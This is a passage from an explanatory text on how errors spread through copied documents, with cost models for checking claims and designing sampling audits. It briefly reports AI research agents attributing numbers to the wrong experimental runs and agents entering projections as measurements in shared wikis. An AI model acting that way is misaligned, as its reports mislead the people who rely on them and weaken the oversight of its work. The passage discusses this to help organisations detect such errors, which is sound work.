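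The twelve papers were also unusual, because only very famous papers collect enough misprints to study. Researchers are more likely to find a little-cited paper directly. Allowing for this, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that authors had read about a third of the papers they cited from one physics journal. An R of 20 per cent is therefore a reasonable example to calculate with, but it is not a constant for every kind of document.

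### From misprints to a contamination share

Simkin and Roychowdhury used their model of copying only for references, but it can be applied to any claim that people repeat. Each time somebody writes a document that states the claim, three things happen.

1. With probability R, the author takes the claim from the underlying evidence.
2. Otherwise, the author copies it from an earlier document, chosen at random.
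3. In either case, the author introduces a fresh error with probability M, the new-error rate.

The contamination share, x, is the fraction of documents stating the claim that state it wrongly. A new document can be wrong because its author made a fresh error, which has probability M. It can also be wrong because the author copied (probability 1 − R), made no fresh error (1 − M), and happened to choose a document that was already wrong (x). Adding these together gives

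chance that the new document is wrong = M + (1 − R)(1 − M)x.

If this chance is higher than the current share, new documents push the share up, and if it is lower they pull it down. The share therefore settles where the two are equal:

x = M + (1 − R)(1 − M)x.

Collecting the terms in x gives the long-run share:

x = M/(R + M − RM).

For the twelve physics papers, M ranged from 0.7 to 4.5 per cent and was highest for a reference with a long page number. The following table uses 2 per cent.

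| Evidence-checking rate (R) | Long-run contamination share (x) | Documents per fresh error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.9% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 9.3% | 4.6 |
| 5% | 29% | 14.5 |

The last column is x divided by M, which is the average number of documents that each fresh error ends up in. Writers in the bottom row make the same number of fresh mistakes as those in the top row but copy far more of each other's. If nobody went back to the evidence, the share would eventually reach 100 per cent however small M was, because errors would keep entering and nobody would restore the correct version.

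Halving M and doubling R reduce the long-run share by almost the same amount, so an organisation can choose whichever is easier. Starting from an R of 20 per cent, halving M cuts the share from 9.3 to 4.8 per cent, and doubling R cuts it to 4.9 per cent.

### Why low checking looks tolerable for a long time

The long run may be very long. If the first document is correct, the share after N documents is approximately

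x = x* × (1 − N^−(R + M − RM)),

where x* is the long-run share. With M at 2 per cent, the share grows as follows.

| R | After 10 documents | After 100 | After 1,000 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 5.8% | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 7.9% | 11% | 29% |

After ten documents, a department that checks 5 per cent of the time has almost the same error share as one that checks 20 per cent of the time. After 1,000 documents, the error shares are 11 per cent in the department that checks less and 7 per cent in the one that checks more, but in the long run they approach 29 and 9 per cent. The department that checks more gets halfway to its long-run share after about 25 documents, while the other takes about 23,000. A manager who cut checking might therefore find little damage a year later.

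The delay depends on the number of documents, not years, so if an organisation uses AI to write ten times as many documents, the delay will last a tenth as long, even if the organisation's error rate does not change. The average M would also rise if careless authors wrote more. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this among authors who cited nonexistent works. Before 2023 those authors had published 27 to 73 per cent fewer papers than comparable authors, depending on the archive, but by 2025 the gap had closed.

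These figures are averages over many claims, and the history of a single claim can differ a lot from them. One of the twelve physics papers had 263 misprinted citations, more than the formula predicts on average for any value of R. In simulations with R at 20 per cent, nearly 5 per cent of runs produced at least that many.

### When the first document is wrong

Simkin and Roychowdhury started their model from a correct document because the first "citation" is the paper itself, which can hardly misprint its own page number. The invented falls report is a worse case. It is the first document in the care authority's store to mention bed sensors, and its 30 per cent figure is wrong. The same equation with this different starting point gives

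x = x* + (1 − x*) × N^−(R + M − RM).

| R | After 10 documents | After 100 | After 1,000 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 13% | 7% | 4% |
| 20% | 64% | 43% | 30% | 9% |
| 5% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 29% |

The share now falls towards its long-run value, because authors who go to the trial bring back the correct figure. But it falls slowly. With R at 20 per cent, 43 of the first 100 documents are wrong, compared with about six if the falls report had been right. (The formula treats N as continuous. Counting one document at a time gives 45 per cent after 100 documents and 31 per cent after 1,000.)

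Agreement between documents is a poor guide to accuracy in this case, because somebody who looks for a second opinion in the store may find only documents that repeat the error. The chance that all of the first ten documents contain the original error is 11 per cent with R at 20 per cent, and 53 per cent with R at 5 per cent.

Careful authors often trace a figure back to the document where it first appeared. That is the right thing to do in Simkin and Roychowdhury's setting, but here it leads to the falls report, and the wrong figure appears to be confirmed. Only authors who go past the falls report to the trial count towards R. Suppose 10 per cent of authors go to the trial, 10 per cent stop at the falls report, and the rest copy from any document in the store. The long-run share is then 55 per cent. If all 20 per cent stopped at the falls report, every document would stay wrong indefinitely.

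Automated checks can fail for the same reason. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers that AI research agents had reported from their own experiments but attributed to the wrong run. A simple check for whether each number appeared anywhere in the agent's output files accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the misattributed numbers, because they were real numbers from other runs. A stricter tool that traced each number to a particular run was right about 78 of the 85 claims it certified. However, it could certify only about a quarter of the claims, and a person still had to check the rest, many of which were correct.

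In practice, AI agents have also written false documents from which errors can spread. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes teams of people and agents who kept shared wikis. Some agents entered projections as measurements, and readers could not tell the two apart. In one case, only an audit kept the bad numbers from accumulating, and the audit was possible because the wiki recorded which person and agent had contributed each experiment.

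### Corrections, influential documents and bad checking tools

In the model, nobody corrects existing documents. Corrections would lower the share, but their effect depends heavily on timing. If the care authority corrects the falls report straight away, it removes the only source of the error. With R at 20 per cent, if it waits until there are 100 documents, about 42 others still contain the wrong figure and authors go on copying them.

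The model also treats R as fixed, but people may be more likely to check a figure when they see documents disagree. An author has more reason to open the trial after finding both 12 and 30 per cent in the store than after finding only 30 per cent. The model may therefore overestimate the spread once a few correct documents exist, and underestimate it in the early stages, when all the documents agree.

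Checking can also decline because each author gains by leaving it to others. Biologists have studied a similar problem since 1988, when Alan Rogers showed that a population whose members can easily copy each other is not necessarily better off than one in which everybody learns for themselves. Copying saves effort while enough others are collecting fresh information, but as copying spreads, there is less of that information to copy. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) applies his model to people who learn from AI systems. Its simulations are very abstract, so they show only that the problem could arise.

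A few documents get most of the attention, partly by luck, so assuming that authors copy every document equally often is another simplification. In *A memory-theoretic account of citation propagation*, Dougherty, Illingworth and Nguyen (2024) simulated 100 equally good articles competing for 1,000 citations. Each article started with a 1 per cent chance of being cited. Because people tend to cite what they have seen before, the first article cited then had almost a 2 per cent chance of being cited next, and small early advantages like this grew into large ones.

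In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) found that copying alone could produce the same inequality. Of roughly 18,500 papers in one physics journal, 44 had at least 500 citations, the number they would expect if each author cited a handful of papers at random and copied some of those papers' references.

In an organisation, a template or an official guideline can have this kind of influence. Suppose R is 20 per cent, half of all authors who copy use one guideline, and the other half copy from documents at random. If the guideline is right, the long-run share is about 3 per cent. If it is wrong and nobody corrects it, the share is 68 per cent. So for a single claim, the accuracy of the most copied document can matter more than the average accuracy of all the others.

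Finally, the model assumes that people who check will find the truth unless they make a fresh error. Tay tested this by asking the free version of ChatGPT to find a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. The chatbot replied that the paper existed, citing a web page that had itself cited the paper. Paid versions sometimes recognised the paper as fake. Some of the 43 citations came from papers dated before ChatGPT's release, although Tay wasn't sure whether the dates were right.

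An author who checks against a contaminated source is in effect copying, so the true R is lower than the organisation thinks. If R appears to be 20 per cent but half of the checks rely on contaminated sources, the true value is 10 per cent, and the long-run share rises from 9 to 17 per cent. According to Tay, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, unlike Google Scholar, appear not to create entries for works they cannot find, which makes them safer databases for checking whether a paper exists.

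### False claims that gain acceptance through new evidence

Nobody in the copying model produces new evidence. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) studies almost the opposite case, in which scientists test a claim repeatedly. Each test gives a positive or negative result, which is sometimes wrong. Journals publish every positive result but only a fraction of the negative ones. Readers update their belief after each publication, without allowing for the unpublished results, until they are sure enough to accept the claim as fact or reject it.

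Suppose a test wrongly supports a false claim 5 per cent of the time and misses a true one 40 per cent of the time. A reader who knows these rates should multiply the odds that the claim is true by 12 after a positive result (0.60/0.05) and divide them by about 2.4 after a negative one (0.95/0.40). If the claim is false, tests will produce about 19 negative results for every positive one, so publishing every result would quickly discredit it. But if journals publish every positive result and only one negative result in ten, readers see about two negatives for each positive. Two negatives divide the odds by only about 5.6, while one positive multiplies them by 12, so belief in the false claim grows with each round of research.

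Nissen and colleagues found that, with these error rates and a strict standard of proof, a false claim was likely to become accepted unless negative results were at least 20 per cent as likely to be published as positive ones. Real publication rates for negative results can be lower. They cite a review of antidepressant trials which found that 37 of 38 positive studies were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative studies were published as negative.

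Demanding more evidence did not reliably help. If the average publication moves readers towards the false claim, asking for more publications only makes it more certain that they will accept it. Publishing negative results more readily as a claim approached acceptance helped a great deal, and this may happen in practice because negative results are more surprising at that point.

Simkin and Roychowdhury describe errors that spread because people do not look at the evidence, while Nissen and colleagues describe false claims that spread because people do not see all of it. Both problems can occur in the same organisation. Suppose an analyst opens the trial, finds that the figure is 12 per cent rather than 30, and uses the correct figure without telling anyone. This adds one correct document to the store, but nobody else learns that the 30 per cent figure failed a check. In Nissen and colleagues'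 terms, the analyst has left a negative result unpublished. Requiring three supporting documents for every claim would fail if all three were copies, in the same way that a stricter standard of proof would.

Nissen and colleagues limit their conclusions to modest facts that rest on one or two dozen studies, and exclude heavily studied and contested claims, such as the link between smoking and cancer. They add that a false fact eventually conflicts with others, which can force a field to reconsider it. A figure in a care authority's planning papers is a good example of a modest fact, but there may be few other facts for it to conflict with.

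### What organisations have not measured

No one has published measurements of R for claims in organisations' internal documents. The estimates from physics are for references, which are easier to copy than to look up. AI could lower R if assistants can consult the original evidence every time, or raise it if they search only a store of old reports.

M is almost as uncertain. Asgari and colleagues, studying AI-written clinical notes, and Laban and colleagues, studying AI editing, found error rates close to the 2 per cent used here, but neither study measured how often a model misstates a claim when repeating it from another document. Baethge and Jergas's figure of 8 per cent for serious quotation errors cannot be used for M either, because it includes errors that authors had copied. Organisations also seldom know how many documents state a given claim, which ones people copy, or how often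 anyone corrects them. Zhao and colleagues note that factual claims in policy memos have no equivalent of a citation index.

An organisation could apply the misprint method to its own documents. Suppose it finds 400 documents that state the same figure. The first is correct, but 40 of the later ones state the figure wrongly, in ten different ways. M is then about 10/400, or 2.5 per cent, and Simkin and Roychowdhury's formula gives an R of about 23 per cent. The calculation fails if the first document was wrong, or if identical errors came from a shared template or AI model rather than from copying. A result based on one figure would also be very unreliable, so the organisation would need to repeat the calculation for many figures.

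If there is time to measure only one of the two rates, it should usually be R. When the first of 100 documents is false and R is 20 per cent, raising M from 1 to 4 per cent increases the contamination share only from 41 to 46 per cent. With M at 2 per cent, the share is 13 per cent if R is 50 per cent, but 81 per cent if R is 5 per cent.

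## Deciding which claims to check

Raising the evidence-checking rate costs money, because somebody has to open the sources. A factory faces a similar choice when parts arrive. It can test every part, or put them all into production and repair whatever fails. In *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming gives a rule for choosing the cheaper option, and the rule also applies to claims.

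### Check everything or nothing

The rule compares the batch error rate p with two costs. The checking cost, k1, is what it costs to check one claim, and the escape cost, k2, is what it costs to let one false claim through. Correcting a false claim also costs something, k, whether somebody finds it now or later. The average cost per claim is

with checking: k1 + pk

without checking: p(k2 + k).

The difference is k1 − pk2, so checking everything is cheaper if p is above k1/k2, and checking nothing is cheaper if p is below it.

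In the invented falls report, 10 of the 200 claims are wrong. Suppose a checker who earns $60 an hour takes six minutes per claim, and each error that gets through costs $300. Checking the whole report costs $1,200, while letting the ten errors through costs $3,000. Checking one claim costs $6, so the break-even error rate is $6/$300, or 2 per cent, well below the report's 5 per cent.

If later authors copy each error into four more documents, and each copy costs as much as the original, one escaped error costs $1,500 and the break-even rate falls to 0.4 per cent. Five documents per error is realistic, since in Simkin and Roychowdhury's model each new error ends up in 4.6 documents on average when authors consult the evidence 20 per cent of the time.

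SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes two of Deming's examples, which show that a low error rate does not by itself determine whether to inspect.

| Case | k1 | k2 | Break-even | Actual error rate | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits for televisions | $0.30 | $30 | 1% | 0.015% | Check none |
| Department store transactions | $0.25 | $500 | 0.05% | 0.1% | Check all |
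| Falls report | $6 | $300 | 2% | 5% | Check all |
| Falls report, each error copied four times | $6 | $1,500 | 0.4% | 5% | Check all |

The television maker wasted nearly $18 per set by testing every circuit. The store needed to check every transaction even though only one in a thousand was wrong.

Checking a random half of the claims may seem a sensible compromise, but it is never the cheapest policy. If a checker examines a fraction f of the claims, the average cost per claim, leaving out corrections, is

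f × k1 + (1 − f) × p × k2.

This cost rises or falls in a straight line as f goes from 0 to 1, so it is always lowest at f = 0 or f = 1. Checking half of the falls report would cost $600 and let through about five errors costing $1,500, for a total of $2,100. Deming describes a manufacturer that tested 65 of every 1,000 aluminium plates for hard disks. This cost 39 cents per plate, compared with 40 cents for testing none and 20 cents for testing them all.

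A random sample is still useful for estimating p (see the next section). Deming warned against choosing, out of ignorance, to check nothing. An organisation needs a record of past results to know that p is reliably below the break-even rate, and occasional further tests to know that it has stayed there.

### When the rule fails

The rule works best when the process that produces the documents is stable, so that each claim's chance of being wrong stays about the same from month to month. In that case, if the organisation already knows p, the errors a reviewer finds in the first 50 claims of a report give no information about the other 150. Deming remarked that a factory using such samples to decide which batches to test in full would do as well, and spend less, by tossing coins.

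Errors in AI-written documents are often unevenly spread, as in İlter's survey papers, where most of the fabrications came from two teams. Suppose one of five reports contains 50 errors and the other four contain none. The average error rate is 5 per cent, so under the rule all five reports should be checked, at a cost of $6,000. Someone who could identify the bad report in advance would spend only $1,200. So when errors cluster, it is worth checking a few claims in each report first.

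The error rate can also change without warning, as it did between the two versions of Claude Opus that Onweller and colleagues tested. When an organisation adopts a new model, it should measure p again before relying on old results.

For a process too erratic to predict, Deming recommended a rule that Joyce Orsini had developed in a 1982 dissertation:

- If k2 is at least 1,000 times k1, check everything.
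- If k2 is between 10 and 1,000 times k1, check 200 items, and check the rest only if at least one of the 200 is wrong.
- If k2 is less than 10 times k1, check nothing.

The escape cost in the falls report is 50 times the checking cost, so this rule calls for a sample of 200 claims, which is the whole report. The rule would save work only on a larger batch, such as 50 reports written with the same tool. Even then, a batch with a 2 per cent error rate would have a 98 per cent chance of failing the test.

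Estimating k2 is often harder than estimating p. Deming thought the business a company loses through dissatisfied customers could be enormous and was impossible to estimate. But an organisation only needs to know which side of the break-even point it is on. With p at 5 per cent and k1 at $6, checking pays if an escaped error costs more than $120 ($6/0.05) on average. A manager may not know whether a wrong figure in a budget paper costs $500 or $5,000, but still be fairly sure it costs more than $120.

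Rare disasters make past experience misleading. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 escaped errors cost $100 each and the other one costs $1 million. The average is about $1,100, which gives a break-even rate of 0.5 per cent. A department that reviewed its last 50 errors would have a 95 per cent chance of finding no disasters. If it found none, it would put k2 at $100 and the break-even rate at 6 per cent, and would wrongly stop checking documents with an error rate of 5 per cent. Some errors, such as a wrong drug dose, do harm that nobody should average against clerical savings. Claims that could contain such errors need checking whatever the break-even rate is.

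### Ranking claims by consequence and reuse

The claims in a report differ in how likely they are to be wrong, how much harm they could do and how long they take to check. Deming dealt with the same problem for products that contain many different parts. His solution, which he credited to two engineers at AT&T, was to apply the rule to each part separately. For claims that later authors may copy, the calculation becomes

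expected saving = chance of being wrong × cost per document × number of documents − checking cost.

The number of documents includes the original and any later ones likely to repeat the claim. These invented estimates for the falls report show how the ranking works.

| Claim | Chance of being wrong | Cost per document | Documents | Checking cost | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safe dose of a sedative | 1% | $20,000 | 2 | $30 | $370 |
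| The effect of bed sensors on falls | 10% | $500 | 5 | $12 | $238 |
| The number of care homes in the region | 2% | $100 | 10 | $2 | $18 |
| The year the first sensor went on sale | 10% | $10 | 1 | $3 | −$2 |

The sedative dose is the first claim to check, even though it is probably right. An error in the number of care homes would do little harm in one document, but planners will use the number repeatedly, and it takes two minutes to check. The year is not worth checking, and the analyst could delete it.

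If there isn't time to check every claim with a positive saving, the checker should start with those where each dollar of checking avoids the most expected loss. The sensor claim comes first, at $21 per dollar, followed by the dose at $13 and the number of homes at $10.

Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, but rough categories are enough to separate the first three claims from the last. A claim should get a high reuse estimate if it is a single memorable figure, appears in a summary or template, or covers a subject that no other document in the store covers. A claim that a decision depends on should get a high estimate of harm even if nobody will copy it, as with the invented cases in the Georgia divorce order.

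*sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a citation-checking program that also ranks references, but by their role in the paper that cites them. The program gives a weight of 1.0 to a reference cited as evidence for a specific claim and 0.2 to one that only provides background. This weighting is sensible for judging the paper itself, but it can underrate the risk to later readers, who often borrow background claims, as they did with the irrigation figures.

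### How much a human check achieves

The calculation above holds only if a checker finds every error. If the checker finds only a fraction d of them, the break-even rate rises to k1/(d × k2). With d at 50 per cent, the falls report's break-even rate rises from 2 per cent to 4, and a full check would save only $300.

Ordinary reviewing catches few fabricated references. Samsonau notes that each of the 100 that GPTZero found in papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference had passed three to five expert reviewers. Those reviewers were mainly judging the research, so this does not show what they would have found if asked to check the references. Still, having several reviewers is no substitute for assigning that check to one of them.

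Checkers may disagree about whether a source supports a claim. In a test for *GANDR* (2026), a system that audits AI-written legal answers, two people with legal training independently labelled 148 claims as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. They apparently agreed on 131, or 89 per cent. Deming warned that one inspector may agree with another out of fear or a feeling of incompetence, so two checkers should write down their verdicts before comparing them.

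Hard cases can take much longer than six minutes. Sixteen people spent a month checking the references that Xu and colleagues' software flagged. If they worked full time, they took about an hour per reference, including a second check of each. With labour at $60 an hour and an escape cost of $300, the break-even rate would be 20 per cent. Checking would still have saved money, because 29 per cent of the flagged references were invalid, but an hour per reference would be far too much for an ordinary reference list.

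Checkers spend much of their time finding the relevant passage. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests a way to reduce this time, in which AI models answering clinical questions attach a word-for-word quotation from the source to each claim. Software can confirm that the quotation appears in the source, so the reader only has to judge whether it supports the claim. If this cut the checking time from six minutes to two, the break-even rate for the falls report would fall from 2 to 0.7 per cent. A genuine quotation can still mislead if the next sentence in the source qualifies it, so readers need to read the surrounding text for important claims.

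An organisation can measure its own d and k1 by planting known errors in a few drafts, timing the checkers and counting the errors they find. It must then remove the planted errors before anyone files the drafts.

### Why people check too little

Even when checking would save an organisation money, the person best placed to do it may have little reason to. The author spends the time counted in k1, while later readers bear most of k2. Suppose an error in the falls report costs the authority $1,500, but the analyst's own team bears only $60 of that. The authority's break-even rate is 0.4 per cent, but the team's is 10 per cent, so at an error rate of 5 per cent the team saves money by not checking.

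*CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a market failure in which authors gain from writing faster, while everyone else shares the harm from less reliable information. AI has made plausible references almost effortless to produce, but readers, reviewers and editors still have to spend time verifying them.

Readers may not check a claim because they assume somebody else already has. A reader who would lose $300 by relying on a false claim, and thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of being false, faces an expected loss of $15, so a $6 check is worthwhile. If the reader believes there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody has already checked the claim and corrected any error, the perceived chance of an error falls to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to $3, and the check no longer seems worthwhile. If every reader reasons this way, nobody checks. If five readers all check, they spend $30 to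 learn what the author could have found out for $6, or probably less if the sources were still open.

The survey by Xu and colleagues suggests that many researchers rely on each other in this way. Of 94 respondents, 91.5 per cent held authors mainly responsible for the accuracy of references, and 3.2 per cent named reviewers. Yet 41.5 per cent had copied reference entries without checking them. Of the 30 respondents who answered as reviewers, 76.7 per cent did not check references thoroughly, and 80 per cent had never suspected a submission of containing fake ones. When asked about suspicious references in published papers, 44.4 per cent chose to verify them privately or ignore them, so a reader who finds an error may not tell anyone.

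The survey is small. Its question about copying asked whether respondents had *ever* done it, so the 41.5 per cent includes people who did it once. The result for reviewers represents 23 people, and even a random sample of that size would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 59 to 88 per cent. The sample was not random, since Xu and colleagues recruited computer scientists through social media and direct emails.

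Respondents may also have exaggerated their diligence. Xu and colleagues suspect this because 86.7 per cent claimed to verify references. They also state that participants who used AI inserted more invalid references than those who did not, but none of the survey's 40 questions measured this. The survey is reasonable evidence that reviewers cannot be relied on to catch what authors miss, but it only weakly supports estimates of how often either group checks.

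### Making authors bear the cost

One remedy is to penalize authors for unchecked errors. In May 2026 the preprint archive arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain clear proof that they did not check a language model's output. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who made the announcement, gave as examples hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make changes, 404 Media reported. Dietterich argued that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper".

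arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the ban is stricter enforcement of existing rules. Software identifies suspect papers, and readers can report those it misses. All co-authors are normally responsible if they agreed to be listed. If a collaboration has thousands of members, arXiv would expect it to find and discipline the one responsible. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year, but some may then submit only peer-reviewed work, typically until they have submitted three such papers.

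According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. A severe penalty can still deter people even if arXiv seldom catches anyone. Suppose an author thinks that an unchecked paper has a 10 per cent chance of containing a fabricated reference, that arXiv would notice it one time in 20, and that a ban would cost $20,000 in lost opportunities. The expected penalty is $100. Using software to confirm that 50 references exist costs much less than that, so a self-interested author would do it.

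Opening all 50 sources at six minutes each would cost $300 and do little to reduce the risk of a ban. A misquoted source is rarely incontrovertible proof that an author failed to check AI output, because people misquote sources too. The ban therefore gives authors a good reason to remove fabricated references, but a much weaker one to check what real sources contain.

In October 2026 arXiv also limited each author to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that the archive had received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that these had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so a weak submission uses up one of its author's two monthly submissions as well as a moderator's time.

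Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteer moderators have, even though AI lets some researchers produce sound results much faster. The criticism is fair because the limit restricts careful and careless authors alike. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

The limit did not immediately reduce the number of submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported 42,000 new papers in October. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by less than 1 per cent. One month is too short to judge the policy, and the number of submissions does not show whether authors are checking their papers more carefully.

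An employer has gentler options than a ban. It can require authors to attach the passage that supports each important claim, give them paid time for checking, and charge the cost of correcting an error to the team that made it.

### What software can check

Software is well suited to checking that a reference exists. Abbonato's free tool searches up to three scholarly databases and compares the results with the reference's title, authors, journal and year. It takes about a minute to check 50 references. Samsonau's program also looks up each reference in a database of more than 60,000 retractions, which few authors or reviewers would do by hand. Tay says academic search tools are reliable because they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code instead of the language model.

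A match in a reliable database is strong evidence that a paper exists, but a person usually has to investigate a failed match. The savings therefore depend on how often the tool flags real references. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for such tools, concludes that the false-alarm rate determines whether an organisation can use one. If a person's time costs $6 per flagged reference, checking the flags from a list of 1,000 references, four of them fabricated, would cost about $84 with a tool that has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. With RefChecker's false-alarm rate in Badalova and Mayr's test, it would cost about $3,000.

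Headline accuracy figures can hide this problem. Samsonau reports that sciwrite-lint found 98.5 per cent of the 68 errors planted in 30 papers. The errors were all broken links within the papers, such as a citation with no entry in the reference list, so the figure does not measure how well the program detects fabricated papers or unsupported claims. In the full test it produced 65 findings per paper, about three-quarters of them references it could not match. A person spending six minutes on each finding would need six and a half hours to review one paper.

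Judging whether a source supports a claim is harder than checking that its link works. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, a way of approximating mathematical functions, is a finite sum. The claim cites a calculus textbook that covers the subject but defines the series as an infinite sum. Ordinary code can confirm that the link works, but a person or a language model has to read the text to find the contradiction. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that verifying support for legal citations remains hard even when the checker already has the right case, because a case can concern the right topic without supporting the point.

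*GANDR* measured how well an AI checker does this. The checker gave the same verdict as the human annotators 45.8 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.275, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The checker was worst at identifying miscited claims. The annotators agreed with only 15 of the 35 claims it labelled as miscited.

These results make the checker look worse than it would in ordinary use. The researchers chose equal numbers of claims from each of the checker's four verdicts, but most claims in a typical document may be supported and easy to check. The checker and the annotators also often agreed that a claim lacked full support but disagreed about how to classify the problem. However, the test could not detect claims that the software missed when it split the text into statements. Such a checker is better suited to choosing what a person should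 read next than to giving a final verdict.

Even an imperfect checker can save money when used in that way. Suppose an AI checker costs 10 cents per claim, catches eight of the ten errors in the falls report and wrongly flags 19 of the 190 true claims. A person then checks the 27 flagged claims and makes no mistakes.

| Policy | Checking | Escaped errors at $300 each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
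| A person checks everything | $1,200 | $0 | $1,200 |
| AI checks everything, a person checks what it flags | $182 | $600 | $782 |

The AI checker is the cheapest option here, but the two errors it misses cost more if other authors reuse the report. Once a missed error costs more than about $500, having a person check everything is cheaper. A person should therefore check the highest-ranked claims even if the AI checker has passed them.

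### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

An AI checker is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the document. Suppose the checker misses five of the falls report's ten errors for this reason, and catches 80 per cent of the other five. It then finds four errors instead of eight, and the total cost rises to $1,958, which is more than having a person check everything. Running the same checker again doesn't solve this, because it will miss the five shared errors every time.

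Samsonau cites two 2024 papers that found language models often made their answers worse when they tried to correct them without outside help. Samsonau attributes this to models having the same blind spots when they evaluate as when they write. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Results from *OpenBioRQ* suggest it has not disappeared. The models GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether papers cited by three models supported the claims attached to them.

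| Model that wrote the citations | Wrong papers according to GLM-5.1 | According to Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 13.1% | 7.6% |

GLM-5.1 was the stricter judge of the other two models' citations but the more lenient judge of its own. The difference on its own citations is only about eight of 97, so it could be chance. But such a difference would also appear if a model made the same mistakes when checking citations as when writing them.

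Using a different company's model as the checker should help, though models trained on much the same text may still share errors. Agreement between several AI judges is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. In the study that used the Taylor series example, the researchers scored eight AI judges against answers from a panel of six language models, so a judge could score well by sharing the panel's mistakes. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a checker that by default uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to verify each citation and to review the result, so the review is less independent than it appears.

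A contaminated database causes the same problem for any checker, human or AI. Google Scholar, for example, has entries for papers that do not exist. To test the 30 per cent figure, a checker needs the trial report, not the care authority's other documents. If the checker cannot obtain the report, it should return "not checked".

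## Auditing documents by sample

Whether checking every claim in a batch is worthwhile depends on the batch's error rate. An organisation can estimate that rate with a sampling audit, in which it checks a random selection of the claims. Checking only a few claims that seem doubtful is not a sampling audit, because their error rate may be very different from that of the rest.

### The procedure

1. Define the unit as one checkable claim. "The sensors cost £140 each and cut falls by 12 per cent" contains two.
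2. List every claim in the batch, which may be one report or a year's filings. If software makes the list, read a few pages by hand to see what it missed.
3. Number the claims and have a computer draw the sample at random.
4. Check each sampled claim against evidence from outside the document, following written instructions that stay the same throughout.
5. Mark the claim as right, wrong or not checkable, and score how serious each error is.
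6. Estimate the error rate, with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.
7. Act on a threshold set before the draw, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the result.

The written instructions have to settle borderline cases in advance. For *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, researchers split ten randomly chosen clinical reports into phrases and used a separate category for deductions, which the patient's notes did not state but a clinician could reasonably infer. Without such a rule, one checker would count a deduction as an error and another would not.

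The document under audit should not influence the search for evidence. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) describes an encyclopedia written by language models and an audit of 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. The auditing software searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so an article's wording could not bias the search towards pages that agreed with it.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) used a severity scale from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm). Doctors gave a 2 to a draft note that called an electrocardiogram an echocardiogram, and a 4 to one that wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes.

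Some claims will be impossible to check because the evidence is missing. Under *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's sampling standard, American financial auditors consider whether counting such items as wrong would change their conclusion, and look for other evidence if it would. İlter made a similar calculation for four references he could not resolve. If all four were fabricated, his rate would rise from 0.14 to 0.19 per cent, which is still very low.

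That calculation gives an upper limit rather than a best estimate. In *Beyond fabrication*, a strict automated checker failed to certify many of the numbers in AI-written papers. Human annotators could trace 57 per cent of the uncertified numbers to the right source in one sample and 72 per cent in another.

### How many claims to check

The formula for errors in long reports also works for samples. If a fraction p of the claims in a batch are wrong, then for n claims drawn at random

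chance of finding no error = (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, an auditor needs this to be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

This gives a sample of 29 claims if 10 per cent are wrong, 59 if 5 per cent are wrong and 299 if 1 per cent are wrong.

The formula assumes a very large batch. In a small one, each correct claim the auditor checks and sets aside raises the proportion of errors among the rest, so the invented falls report, with 10 wrong claims out of 200, needs a sample of about 51, which is still a quarter of the report. For large batches the size hardly matters, and a sample of 59 works almost as well for a store of 200,000 claims as for one of 2,000. Sampling a year's filings as one batch therefore takes much less checking than sampling each report separately.

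An auditor who finds no errors can turn the formula round and ask how high the error rate could plausibly be. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3/n.

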